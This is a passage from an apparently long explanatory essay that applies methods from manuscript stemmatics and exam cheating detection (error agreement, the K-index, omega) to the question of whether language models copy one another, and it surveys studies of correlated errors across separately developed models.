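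Suppose we find a fifth manuscript, E, that has "mares" and "bell" but lacks "at Thirsk". E shares its omission with C, which shares "nuns" with B. No simple tree accounts for both agreements. If C and E took the omission from a common ancestor within B's family, that ancestor should have had "nuns", and so should E. We can't tell from the table whether E's scribe replaced "nuns" after looking at A, C's scribe took "nuns" from a relative of B, or two scribes skipped the same two words.

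Maas thought there was no remedy for contamination. The Italian scholar Giorgio Pasquali argued in 1934 that many works had mixed histories, and that editors needed methods that did not assume a single line of descent. One modern response, developed for the Greek New Testament, is to work out a small tree of the readings at each disputed passage and then combine the results, so that a manuscript can have different ancestors in different places. This is more realistic than one big tree, but editors must judge which reading came from which at every disputed passage.

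### Bédier's complaint about two-branched trees

Joseph Bédier, a French medievalist, objected that editors kept producing trees that divided into two branches at the top. With three branches, an editor would normally have to accept a reading that two of them shared, but with two branches that disagreed, the editor was free to choose. Bédier suspected that editors went on finding shared errors until only two groups remained, perhaps without realising it. He preferred to print the text of a single good manuscript.

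One reply is that two-branched trees should be common anyway because so many manuscripts have perished. The University of Zurich describes a simulation by Michael Weitzman in which many early branches soon died out.

This effect can be strong. Suppose scribes made five copies directly from each original, and each copy had a one in five chance of leaving descendants that survive today. Among works with at least two surviving lines of descent, 78% would have exactly two. So a two-branched tree can be correct, and a large number of them doesn't prove that editors were biased. But the calculation gives no reason to trust any particular tree, and Bédier's worry about editors who search until they get a convenient answer remains reasonable.

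### Tests on known copying histories

The Copystree experiment produced 24 complete copying histories, most of them from Italian texts, during two days at Sapienza University in Rome. Pompei and colleagues gave only the finished copies to three tree-building programs and compared the results with the true histories. The programs counted the single-letter changes needed to turn one copy into another, and nobody selected significant errors for them.

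One way to score a program's tree is to take four copies at a time and check whether the tree divides them in a way that fits the true history. On average, the programs got between 10% and 19% of these groups wrong, depending on the program and the type of damage, compared with about 50% for random trees. A stricter measure is the share of the tree's internal branches that contradict the true history. This averaged 30% to 51% for the programs and 74% to 85% for random trees. The programs were therefore good at broad groupings but often put individual copies in the wrong place. Results varied widely from one text to another.

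In 2009, Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä reported a harder test from Finland. Seventeen volunteers and the organisers used pencil and paper to copy an old Finnish poem about the death of Bishop Henry. According to Merivuori and Roos, this produced 67 copies, some made from more than one source. The organisers gave the programs only 37 of the copies, some with words removed, and kept back the other 30 to imitate lost manuscripts.

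The scoring rule takes three copies at a time and checks whether the program correctly decides which of two is closer to the third. A random guess scores about 50%. The University of Helsinki lists these results for the Finnish poem and for a second, simpler tradition:

| Method | Finnish poem | Second tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Compression method by Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki | 76.0% | 79.9% |
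| Parsimony (the tree with the fewest changes) | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| Neighbour-joining (repeatedly pairs close relatives) | 64.4% | 81.5% |
| ParsimonySplits | 56.8% | 83.7% |
| CompLearn, a general compression program | 52.7% | 81.5% |

The best score on the poem was only about halfway between guessing and a perfect answer, and it came from a method the organisers had devised. A method's score on one tradition also poorly predicted its score on another. ParsimonySplits did best on the second tradition but was not far above chance on the Finnish poem.

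Merivuori and Roos found that CompLearn failed partly because it tended to group manuscripts that had lost a lot of text, even when they were not closely related. The program rates two texts as similar if they compress efficiently together, and copies missing the same passage had no words there that could differ. When Merivuori and Roos filled the gaps with words drawn at random from the same position in the other copies, the score rose from 53% to 61%.

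In a separate run of the experiment, described by the University of Helsinki, a standard neighbour-joining program scored 67.9% for grouping the copies and 58.5% for their order of descent. The program doesn't infer which copy came from which, so the 58.5% is a baseline and not a fair measure of what is possible.

These results weaken the claim that editors should ignore everything except significant errors. Programs that counted every difference recovered a good part of the true copying history, even though no one had marked which readings were wrong. But neither experiment compared such a program with an editor who worked from selected errors on the same copies, so we can't conclude that counting everything is better. Tara Andrews and Caroline Macé addressed this question more directly in 2013 by checking different kinds of variation against both artificial and medieval copying histories.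 Some of their results cast doubt on the usual practice of discarding spelling changes as trivial.

The University of Helsinki's lexicon treats "common errors" as a traditional name for shared innovations, which need not be errors. A scribe who changes "begin" to "start" has not made a mistake, but the change, like other arbitrary choices, can still show that manuscripts belong to the same family. Identifying a reading as an error mainly helps the editor work out which reading came later.

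### From manuscripts to language models

Most of the difficulties that editors face have a counterpart in language models:

| Difficulty with manuscripts | Counterpart in models | Likely effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two scribes make the same slip | A question leads unrelated models to the same wrong answer | Unrelated models look related |
| A later scribe corrects an error | A developer trains a copy further on better answers | A copy looks independent |
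| A scribe uses several manuscripts | A developer merges several models or trains on the outputs of several teachers | No single tree is correct |
| An intermediate copy is lost | A company never releases an intermediate model | Indirect copying looks direct |
| Two manuscripts lack the same passage | Two models refuse the same questions | Incomplete sets of answers look alike |

Contamination is probably the most serious of these, because developers routinely combine sources. (Machine-learning researchers normally use the word for test questions that have leaked into a model's training data.) A tree doesn't fit such a history, but comparing one pair of models at a time can still work. If a student model repeats 15% of one teacher's answers and 15% of another's, a shared mistake with a background rate of 0.02 still gives a likelihood ratio of about 8 for either teacher, compared with 15.7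 for a student that repeats 30% of a single teacher's answers.

Separative errors are much less useful for language models than for manuscripts. A scribe was supposed to reproduce the whole text, so one phrase missing from C but present in B could show that B did not derive from C. A student model may never have seen the teacher's answer to a particular question, and further training can remove an answer it did learn, so a single mismatch is only weak evidence against copying.

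Recognising an error doesn't show which model copied the other, either. An editor can tell that "mares" came before "nuns" because the original had "mares", but there was no original model that answered everything correctly. Release dates and training records are better evidence of which model came first.

The biggest difference is that editors assume all the manuscripts of a work are related and ask how, while with language models it is often disputed whether two are related at all. A tree-building program can't settle this, because it will draw a tree even for unrelated models. Stemma, a test for language models, borrows the editors' method. Anyone who does this first needs to know how much unrelated models agree.

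## How do examiners tell copying from shared ignorance?

Examiners have long measured how much unrelated people agree. *Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams* (Nelson, 2006) dates the first statistical indices of cheating to the late 1920s. Multiple-choice exams suit such comparisons because every candidate picks from the same short lists of options and the answer key shows which answers are wrong. Many standard tests for language models have the same format. Unlike editors of manuscripts, examiners can find out how often innocent pairs agree, because they know that two candidates who sat an exam in different cities did not see each other's papers.

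### Counting identical mistakes

Angoff (1972), in *The Development of Statistical Indices for Detecting Cheaters*, used presumably innocent pairs of candidates as controls. He drew them from three samples of answers to the SAT, the American university entrance test. In two samples, no candidate could have copied from any other. The third came from a single test centre that he took to be free of cheating. An investigator could then check whether a suspicious pair agreed more than the control pairs did. This approach requires innocent controls but no theory of how students choose their answers.

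David Harpp, a chemist at McGill University in Montreal, developed a program to compare students' wrong answers after an informant reported cheating but would not name the cheats, according to McGill News' *High Tech Cheating*. A class of 500 has about 125,000 possible pairs of students. The program found several pairs with many identical wrong answers, and the students in each pair had sat close together.

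The index that Harpp and his colleague James Hogan published in 1993 divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that both candidates got wrong. In the example from *Harpp and Hogan (1993) Response Similarity Index*, two candidates who miss the same five questions and choose the same wrong option on four of them score 0.8. Researchers now compute the same ratio, called error agreement, for language models. Harpp and Hogan also estimated how many identical answers a pair would give by chance. They treated a pair as suspicious only if its count was at least five standard deviations above that estimate, which should happen to about three innocent pairs in ten million.

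In 1996 Harpp, Hogan and Jennings proposed a simpler ratio, the number of identical wrong answers divided by the number of questions the two candidates answered differently. After more than a hundred exams, they reported that a value of about 1.0 or higher was almost always a sign of cheating. They said the exam should have about thirty questions or more and a class average below 80%, and the pair should share at least six identical errors.

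Nelson tested this threshold on an exam that met the conditions. More than three thousand candidates at many venues answered sixty questions, which gave almost five million pairs. Forty pairs scored 1.0 or higher, but only two of those pairs sat the exam at the same venue, so at least 38 were false alarms. One of the two pairs that could have copied had the same surname and sat in adjacent seats. They shared fifteen identical errors and differed on two questions.

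The ratio of identical errors to differing answers is least reliable for good students, because they agree on nearly all the right answers and so have few differences to divide by. Two candidates at different venues scored 51 and 53 out of 60. They had six identical errors and differed on only four questions, so their ratio was 1.5. Nelson found that excluding pairs with scores of 80% or more would have removed 24 of the 40 alarms. A national exam also has about forty times as many pairs to compare as a class of 500, so a rule that works in the class can flag more pairs by chance in the exam.

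### A calculation with the K-index

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, used a measure called the K-index, for which Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, set out the theory. It treats one candidate as the possible source and the other as the possible copier. Suppose the source got w questions wrong, and the suspect gave the same wrong answer on m of them. If an innocent candidate would match each of the source's errors with probability p, the K-index is the chance of m or more matches:

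K = the sum, for j from m to w, of (w choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(w − j).

Here "w choose j" is the number of ways to pick j questions out of w. The investigator estimates p from candidates who made about as many mistakes as the suspect, because weaker candidates have more chances to match an error.

*Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics* takes the case of a source with twenty errors and a suspect who matches eighteen. The table gives K for this case and two less extreme ones, at two values of p:

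| Matches out of 20 errors | K if p = 0.2 | K if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 385 | 1 in 4 |
| 12 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 18 |
| 18 | 1 in 30 billion | 1 in 200,000 |

Twelve matches look like strong evidence of copying if an innocent candidate would match one error in five. But examiners would regularly see twelve matches if the rate were two in five, which is quite possible when the questions have tempting wrong options. Eighteen matches are very hard to explain by chance at either rate.

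The K-index also cannot detect copying from a source with no wrong answers, a case Lewis and Thayer (1998) raise in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*. With no errors to match, K equals 1 even if the neighbour copied the whole paper.

### Counting every answer

Later indices also count matching right answers. The best known is omega, which James Wollack published in 1997. *Wollack Omega* explains that it developed from an index Frary, Tideman and Watts proposed twenty years earlier. For each question, the investigator estimates the probability that the suspect, working alone, would choose the same option as the source. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches. Omega is the number of matches above that expectation, divided by the standard deviation.

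The probabilities come from a statistical model of the whole exam. The model gives each option one number for its general popularity and another for how that popularity changes with ability. It multiplies the second number by the candidate's estimated ability, adds the first, and converts the totals for a question's options into probabilities. It can therefore represent a wrong answer that attracts weak candidates but hardly any strong ones.

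Suppose a source gets thirty questions right and twenty wrong. The suspect, working alone, would match each right answer with probability 0.6 and each wrong one with probability 0.2. The expected number of matches is 18 + 4 = 22, and the standard deviation is √(30 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 3.2. The suspect matches 23 right answers and 10 wrong ones. That makes 33 matches, 11 more than expected, so omega is 11/3.2, or about 3.4. Under the normal distribution, an innocent candidate would score that high about once in 3,100 times. The K-index, which uses only the ten matching errors, gives a probability of 1 in 385.

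The normal distribution is only an approximation here. Van der Linden and Sotaridona worked out the exact distribution of the number of chance matches in *Detecting Answer Copying When the Regular Response Process Follows a Known Response Model* (2006). Their method, the generalized binomial test, treats each question as an independent trial with its own probability of a match. For the same suspect, it gives a probability of about 1 in 1,900.

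Simulations generally favour including the right answers. *Two new statistics to detect answer copying* (Meijer and Sotaridona, 2001) tested two new indices. S1 counts only matching errors, like the K-index, but models them with a different probability distribution. S2 also counts matching right answers. The simulated exams had 40 or 80 questions and 100 or 500 candidates, and copiers copied 10% to 40% of their answers. Both indices kept to their intended false positive rates, and S2 detected significantly more copying than two versions of the K-index. *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying* (Sotaridona and Meijer, 2002) found that omega also caught more copiers than the K-index in groups of 100 and 500, partly because the K-index was cautious and flagged fewer innocent candidates than its threshold allowed.

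Error similarity analysis, an older family of methods, ignores matching right answers, the candidates' overall performance and the popularity of the wrong options. The testing specialist Gregory Cizek, quoted in *Posts on psychometrics*, raised these objections in 1999. He cited two studies that found error similarity analysis the least effective of the three methods they compared.

### What the proof about the best index shows

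Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, gave a mathematical reason for counting matches. If nobody copied, the total number of matches follows the same distribution as in the generalized binomial test. If the suspect copied an answer, the probability of a match on that question is 1. Romero and colleagues proved that the ratio of a total's probability with copying to its probability without copying rises with the total, whichever questions the suspect copied.

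The Neyman–Pearson lemma then implies that if the investigator accuses whenever the total exceeds a cut-off, no other test based on the total catches more copiers at the same false positive rate. The investigator doesn't have to know which questions the suspect copied.

The proof uses only the total number of matches. The K-index uses information that the total leaves out, namely which matches were errors, so the proof does not rank the K-index against the total or show that ignoring right answers is a mistake. It also assumes that the investigator knows every probability exactly.

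The likelihood ratio from the earlier sections can take into account both the number of matches and how they divide between right answers and errors. If a copier would take 40% of the answers from the source, the evidence from the source's twenty errors, with ten matches and ten mismatches, favours copying by about 85 to 1. The thirty right answers favour it by a further 6.4 to 1, for a combined ratio of about 549 to 1. Another suspect with 33 matches, but 27 on right answers and 6 on errors, would have exactly the same omega but a likelihood ratio of only about 31. Right answers add useful evidence, but a method that counts every match equally loses some of the evidence the errors provide.

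Romero and colleagues then tested eight indices on Colombian school exams. For each exam, they took 100,000 pairs of students who had sat it in different rooms, and set every index to flag one innocent pair in a thousand. Across twelve exams, the version of the omega index that used the exact distribution flagged between 1.28 and 1.61 pairs per thousand, and the version that used the normal approximation flagged between 0.52 and 1.07. Romero and colleagues kept four indices after this test and simulated copying by changing students' answers to match the source's on randomly chosen questions. The normal approximation version of omega detected the most copying of the four. Real copiers may behave differently, for instance by copying only when a question is hard.

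More recent work has not settled on a single best method. Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, simulated a thirty-question exam and found that omega, used alone, had the highest false positive rate in every condition they tried. The generalized binomial test did best when they applied it only to candidates whose answers already looked unusual for their ability, partly because this first step reduced the number of people under suspicion.

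### Tempting options and shared teachers

All of these methods can fail if innocent candidates have a reason to make the same mistake. Van der Linden and Sotaridona's *A statistical test for detecting answer copying on multiple-choice tests* (2004) assumes that a candidate who cannot see anyone else's paper either knows the answer or guesses. That leaves out students whose teacher taught them the wrong rule, who will confidently give the same wrong answer as their classmates without copying.

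Examiners can allow for a tempting wrong answer by counting how many candidates chose it. In the statistician George Wesolowsky's method, the probability of a particular wrong answer depends on its share of all the wrong answers to that question. This works for a misconception that is common everywhere, but not for one concentrated in a single classroom, where half the students may make a mistake that only 2% of the country makes.

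The Colombian false positive rates have the same weakness. Students in different rooms usually had different teachers, but an accused pair in the same room often shared one. The true rate for classmates could therefore be well above one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, a room of thirty students contains 870 ways to pair a suspect with a source, so examiners should expect nearly one false flag in a room where nobody copied. The Colombian testing agency did not use the index to accuse individuals. It made all the students in a room retake the exam under stricter supervision if the index flagged more than 60% of them.

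Seating plans offer a separate check, because the index does not use them. Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, verified his method by checking whether flagged pairs had sat next to each other. McManus, Lissauer and Williams (2005), in *Detecting cheating in written medical examinations by statistical analysis*, applied a variant of Angoff's method to eleven British exams for children's doctors. Their program, Acinonyx, searched over six million pairs among 11,518 candidates and flagged thirteen, and the seating plans showed that copying had been physically possible for all thirteen, according to the BMJ's *Computer program can identify cheating* (2005).

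This is encouraging, since a program that flagged pairs at random would have picked many who sat far apart. But friends who revise together may also choose to sit together, and then seating would not separate cheating from shared study. Assigning seats would deal with this, as would comparing neighbours with classmates across the room. Confessions are more direct evidence. *A modified Angoff B screening method for collusion detection* describes a later use of Angoff's approach for online exams, in which most of the flagged students admitted collusion at or before their first meeting and the rest did so later. The false positive rate was therefore very low, but nobody could tell how many cheats the method had missed.

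Another check is whether flagged pairs become rarer when copying is harder. In the Colombian exams of May 2009, everyone in a room took the same subject at once. In October, only a third of them did, and the proportion of flagged pairs fell sharply on most exams. Flagged pairs were also generally rarer where government staff supervised the exam instead of the school. Romero and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not proper experiments, because different kinds of schools may have taken part under each arrangement. Still, it is hard to see why changing the timetable would make so much difference if shared teaching were the whole explanation.

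### Programmers who failed together

Some engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Calculations of how much safer this would be assumed that the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

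Students wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a version they had already tested extensively.

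Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities, which makes it less likely that classmates swapping code caused them.

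The faults themselves suggest a better explanation, which is that a competent person could easily make these mistakes alone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

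When some inputs are harder than others, two programs can fail together more often, even if they don't make the same mistake. Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally difficult and neither program influences the other, both will fail on one input in 10,000. If all the failures fall among the hardest tenth of inputs, each program fails on 10% of those, and both fail on 1% of them, or one input in 1,000 overall. That is ten times as many joint failures, still without any influence between the programs. An examiner who used one average error rate for every question would expect too few joint failures and mistake the effect of hard questions for copying.

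Knight and Leveson stressed that their result came from one small program and might not hold for others. They also counted joint failures whether or not the wrong answers matched. Each test produced 241 results, and a version failed if any of them was wrong. In a follow-up study of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent correlated failures.

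## How often do separately developed models make the same mistake, and why?

Language models from different companies often fail on the same questions, much as Knight and Leveson's independently written programs failed on the same inputs. The models often choose the same wrong answer too. To show copying, an investigator has to find more agreement than separately developed models already have.

### Error agreement on two leaderboards

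Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used public records of multiple-choice tests from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other, Helm, run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and calculated the error agreement, the ratio that Harpp and Hogan used for students.

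| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average error agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement if models guessed uniformly among the wrong options | 0.13 | 0.33 |

If two models both got a Helm question wrong and each picked uniformly at random among the wrong options, they would agree one third of the time, because every question has three wrong options. The expected rate is lower for Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than uniform guessing would predict.

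Some of these pairs are related, which could have raised the averages. Kim and colleagues checked this with a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its error agreement when the others stay the same. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different companies and base architectures had an error agreement of about 0.40. Sharing a company added 0.066, and sharing an architecture added 0.076. On Helm, sharing a company added only 0.022 to a baseline of 0.60.

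More accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially on Helm. For two Helm models from different companies, the regression predicts an error agreement of 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy and 0.52 if both are one standard deviation below. The corresponding predictions for Hugging Face are 0.45 and 0.39.

Models from different companies may still be related. On questions that both Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Undisclosed copying may therefore have raised the averages a little. But it would have to be nearly universal to explain why almost every pair agrees more often than it would if models chose among the wrong answers uniformly at random.

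In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, many with ten options. For each pair of models, Bradley calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which their matching errors exceeded the number expected from uniform guessing. The smallest z-score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15.

A z-score of 13 rules out uniform guessing, but it doesn't show how much two models agree, because it also grows with the number of questions. The median pair had about 4,600 joint errors. If Bradley calculated the z-scores in the usual way, a score of 13.15 on that many errors means the models agreed only about six percentage points more often than chance. The Hugging Face models agreed thirty points more often than chance on a test of similar size and format. Differences in models and prompting may explain some of this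 gap, but Bradley doesn't report the agreement rates that would settle it. Kim and colleagues' figures are the better guide to how far agreement exceeds chance.

### Why uniform guessing is the wrong baseline

An error agreement of 0.60 on Helm is about what we would see if three-quarters of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two. An investigator who treats the three wrong options as equally likely will conclude that almost any two models show copying.

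Suppose two models both miss 100 Helm questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 of them, which is exactly average. Suppose also that a copy would take 30% of these errors from its source. If separately developed models would match on one third of these errors, the results favour copying by about 1.1 million to 1. If they would match on 60%, the same results count against copying by about 28 to 1.

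A single average is still too imprecise to support an accusation of copying, because questions differ. If 90% of the control models that miss a question choose option B, a shared B has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. If 5% choose option C, a shared C has a ratio of 6.7.

### Measures that correct for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It counts agreement on right and wrong answers alike and compares it with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

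CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the models have accuracies a and b and each question has k options, the expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way. CAPA calculates the observed agreement by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging these sums over all the questions. Using probabilities distinguishes a model that barely prefers an option from one that is nearly certain of it. If only the final answers are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1.

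An older measure, error consistency, checks only whether two models are both right or both wrong. If one model says the capital of Australia is Sydney and another says Ballarat, it counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. CAPA avoids this, but it still assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly across the incorrect options. Goel and colleagues explain that option A on one multiple-choice question has nothing to do with option A on the next, so there is no way to estimate how popular A is in general.

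However, other models' choices show how popular an option is on a particular question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built a measure on this idea. They gave 38 models questions from ten tests, asking each question five times, which gives up to 25 pairings of answers for two models on one question. Their measure, correlated wrong-answer agreement, is the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong.

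To find the expected value for a pair, they set the two models aside and look at the remaining 36. For each question, they calculate the probability that two wrong answers drawn from these models are the same, and then average over the questions to get h. If the two models have error rates p and r, the expected value is

h × pr/(p + r − pr).

The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The final score uses the same correction as CAPA, so zero again means the models agree no more than expected.

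Tieman and Markou illustrate the measure with four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the questions shown, two of the pairs agreed more than expected from the other models' choices, and two agreed less.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Two models answer 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 800 right:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
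| Both right | 700 |
| Only the first right | 100 |
| Only the second right | 100 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 60 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 40 |

The two models' error agreement is 0.60. Their CAPA is 0.31, but it would still be 0.23 if they had chosen the same wrong answer on only a third of the questions they both missed. Most of the CAPA score therefore comes from the models getting the same questions right and wrong, not from choosing the same wrong answers.

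The newer measure has a related problem. If the other models also agree on 60% of their joint errors, the pair's agreement on wrong answers is ordinary. But the pair still gets a positive score of 0.14, because both models fail on 100 questions rather than the 40 predicted, which may only mean that some questions are hard. Detecting copying requires separating failing on the same questions from choosing the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines the two and that separating them would be useful.

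The study sorted pairs of models by how similar their answers to open-ended prompts were, measured by how well the texts compressed together. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar group and 0.086 for the least similar, so even models that write quite differently fail together more than the baseline predicts. Shared difficulty could account for much of this excess.

Another correction accounts for each model's own habits, such as choosing certain answer positions more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions to estimate how often two models would match because of these habits alone. It compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models, but on only 46 GPQA questions. One comparison had only twelve shared wrong answers and was not statistically significant. Shuffling also can't correct for an option whose content makes models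 likely to choose it.

### Faulty answer keys

Some answers counted as shared mistakes are correct. On one MMLU-Pro question, all 37 of Bradley's models chose the same option that was marked wrong, and on six others 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. A search for the most widely shared errors on this test would therefore turn up mostly correct answers.

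Bradley regards such cases as exceptional. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and on these the share choosing the most popular wrong option ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, so on roughly half of them fewer than about 61% of the models chose that option. A share of 23% is about what 37 models guessing at random would produce.

Wrong answer keys also explain little of the agreement between models on one set of questions that asked for rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, compared with 0.91 between two answers from the same model. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

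Models' forecasting errors can be correlated even when the answer key is right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it gives as typical for human forecasters. But if all three models sensibly call an event unlikely and it happens, all three will have a large error in the same direction. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the unpredictability of events, and the comparison with human forecasters is reliable only if they answered equally unpredictable questions.

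### Tempting wrong options

People who write tests choose wrong options that look plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers do not say exactly how they calculated this figure. If it is based on the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100% and inflate the average.

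Their ten hardest questions show several ways separate models can make the same mistake. On two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a concrete alternative. Two others were about a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Models that lack the same document can easily make the same plausible guess.

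*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, varied how close the wrong options were to the right one. In Arabic, near-matches from other themes accounted for 34.4% of the errors and options from unrelated groups for 26.9%, a modest difference in the expected direction. In Amharic, where the models did little better than chance, the type of wrong option made almost no difference.

The paper also reports that the most popular wrong option on each question drew an average of 53% to 65% of the wrong answers, depending on the language, and compares this with 33% for an even spread. That comparison is misleading when few models answer incorrectly. If three models choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular option will draw 63% of their answers on average, because at least two of them will usually pick the same option.

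A model can prefer an option because of its wording, even without seeing the question. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages and with the three options in random order. On several questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and asked the model just to pick an option, it still had strong preferences, and in at least one case it preferred the same option as before.

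Some models also prefer particular answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. The preference stayed with the letter when the options were reordered. This result depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it may not matter for most pairs of models. Ali also found patterned errors within a single model when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Shuffling the options and varying the examples would reduce both effects.

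### Misconceptions, web text and tokens

Models also learn mistakes from people. In 2025, chatbots from several companies repeatedly said there was a seahorse emoji, although Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, did not include one. Many people also remember seeing one, so two models that make this claim could both have learned it from the same human misconception.

Shared text can also contain much stranger errors. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have originated when software digitised scientific papers from the 1950s and joined words from neighbouring columns. Mistranslation may have spread it further, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look nearly identical. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic later produced the phrase. They could have learned it from the same papers, even though it would look like one model's idiosyncratic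 error to someone who had never seen it before.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered questions about the features of 300 writing systems and misjudged them in nearly the same directions. The paper attributes this to the same historical biases in their training text. That is plausible, but comparing the finished models can't confirm it. A direct test would be to train models with and without the suspected text.

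Separately developed models can also make the same mistake because they receive words in pieces rather than letter by letter. For example, a program may split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" before a language model processes it. In 2024, models from several companies said the word contained two r's instead of three.

### Agreement about invented facts

Models can even agree about things that do not exist. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from four families write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects and mark one of the four options as correct. The researchers then asked all the models each question in new sessions, with the options shuffled.

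When a model invented questions directly, the models answering them chose the option marked as correct 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a second version, the model first wrote a paragraph about its invented concept and then based a question on it. The answering models never saw the paragraph, but they chose the marked option 86% of the time. On directly invented questions, models did best when they or a model from the same family had written the question, although every pairing of question writer and answerer beat chance.

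Zhou and colleagues tested simple explanations for the models' scores. In the questions based on a paragraph, the option marked correct was often the longest, but always choosing the longest scored lower than the models did. Choosing the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as a free-standing answer scored about 33% on the direct questions and 49% to 56% on those based on a paragraph. Human guessers also did better on the questions based on a paragraph, though still worse than every model. Older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B could not do the task, but some recent small models could, even without training to follow instructions.

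The concepts were new, so the models can't have found the answers in their training data. They may have learned similar ideas of what a correct textbook answer looks like and used clues in the wording of the options. Agreement on an invented fact is weak evidence of copying when both models choose from a short list. Even when models can answer freely, nearly all may give the same answer. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), "oak" made up 95% of the answers that 105 models gave in one category.

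### What happens as models improve

Goel and colleagues found the same trend as Kim and colleagues with a different measure, CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that distillation and further training within one company would not distort the result. CAPA rose with accuracy, and similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. CAPA's assumption about wrong answers could explain part of the trend, though. Capable models may rule out the implausible options and be left with the right answer and one tempting alternative, which would make them agree more when they err.

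More recent models also share many of their failures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. The three leading models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Each pair had only one wrong response, so this shows that the models failed on the same pairs, but not that they would choose the same wrong answer if there were several.

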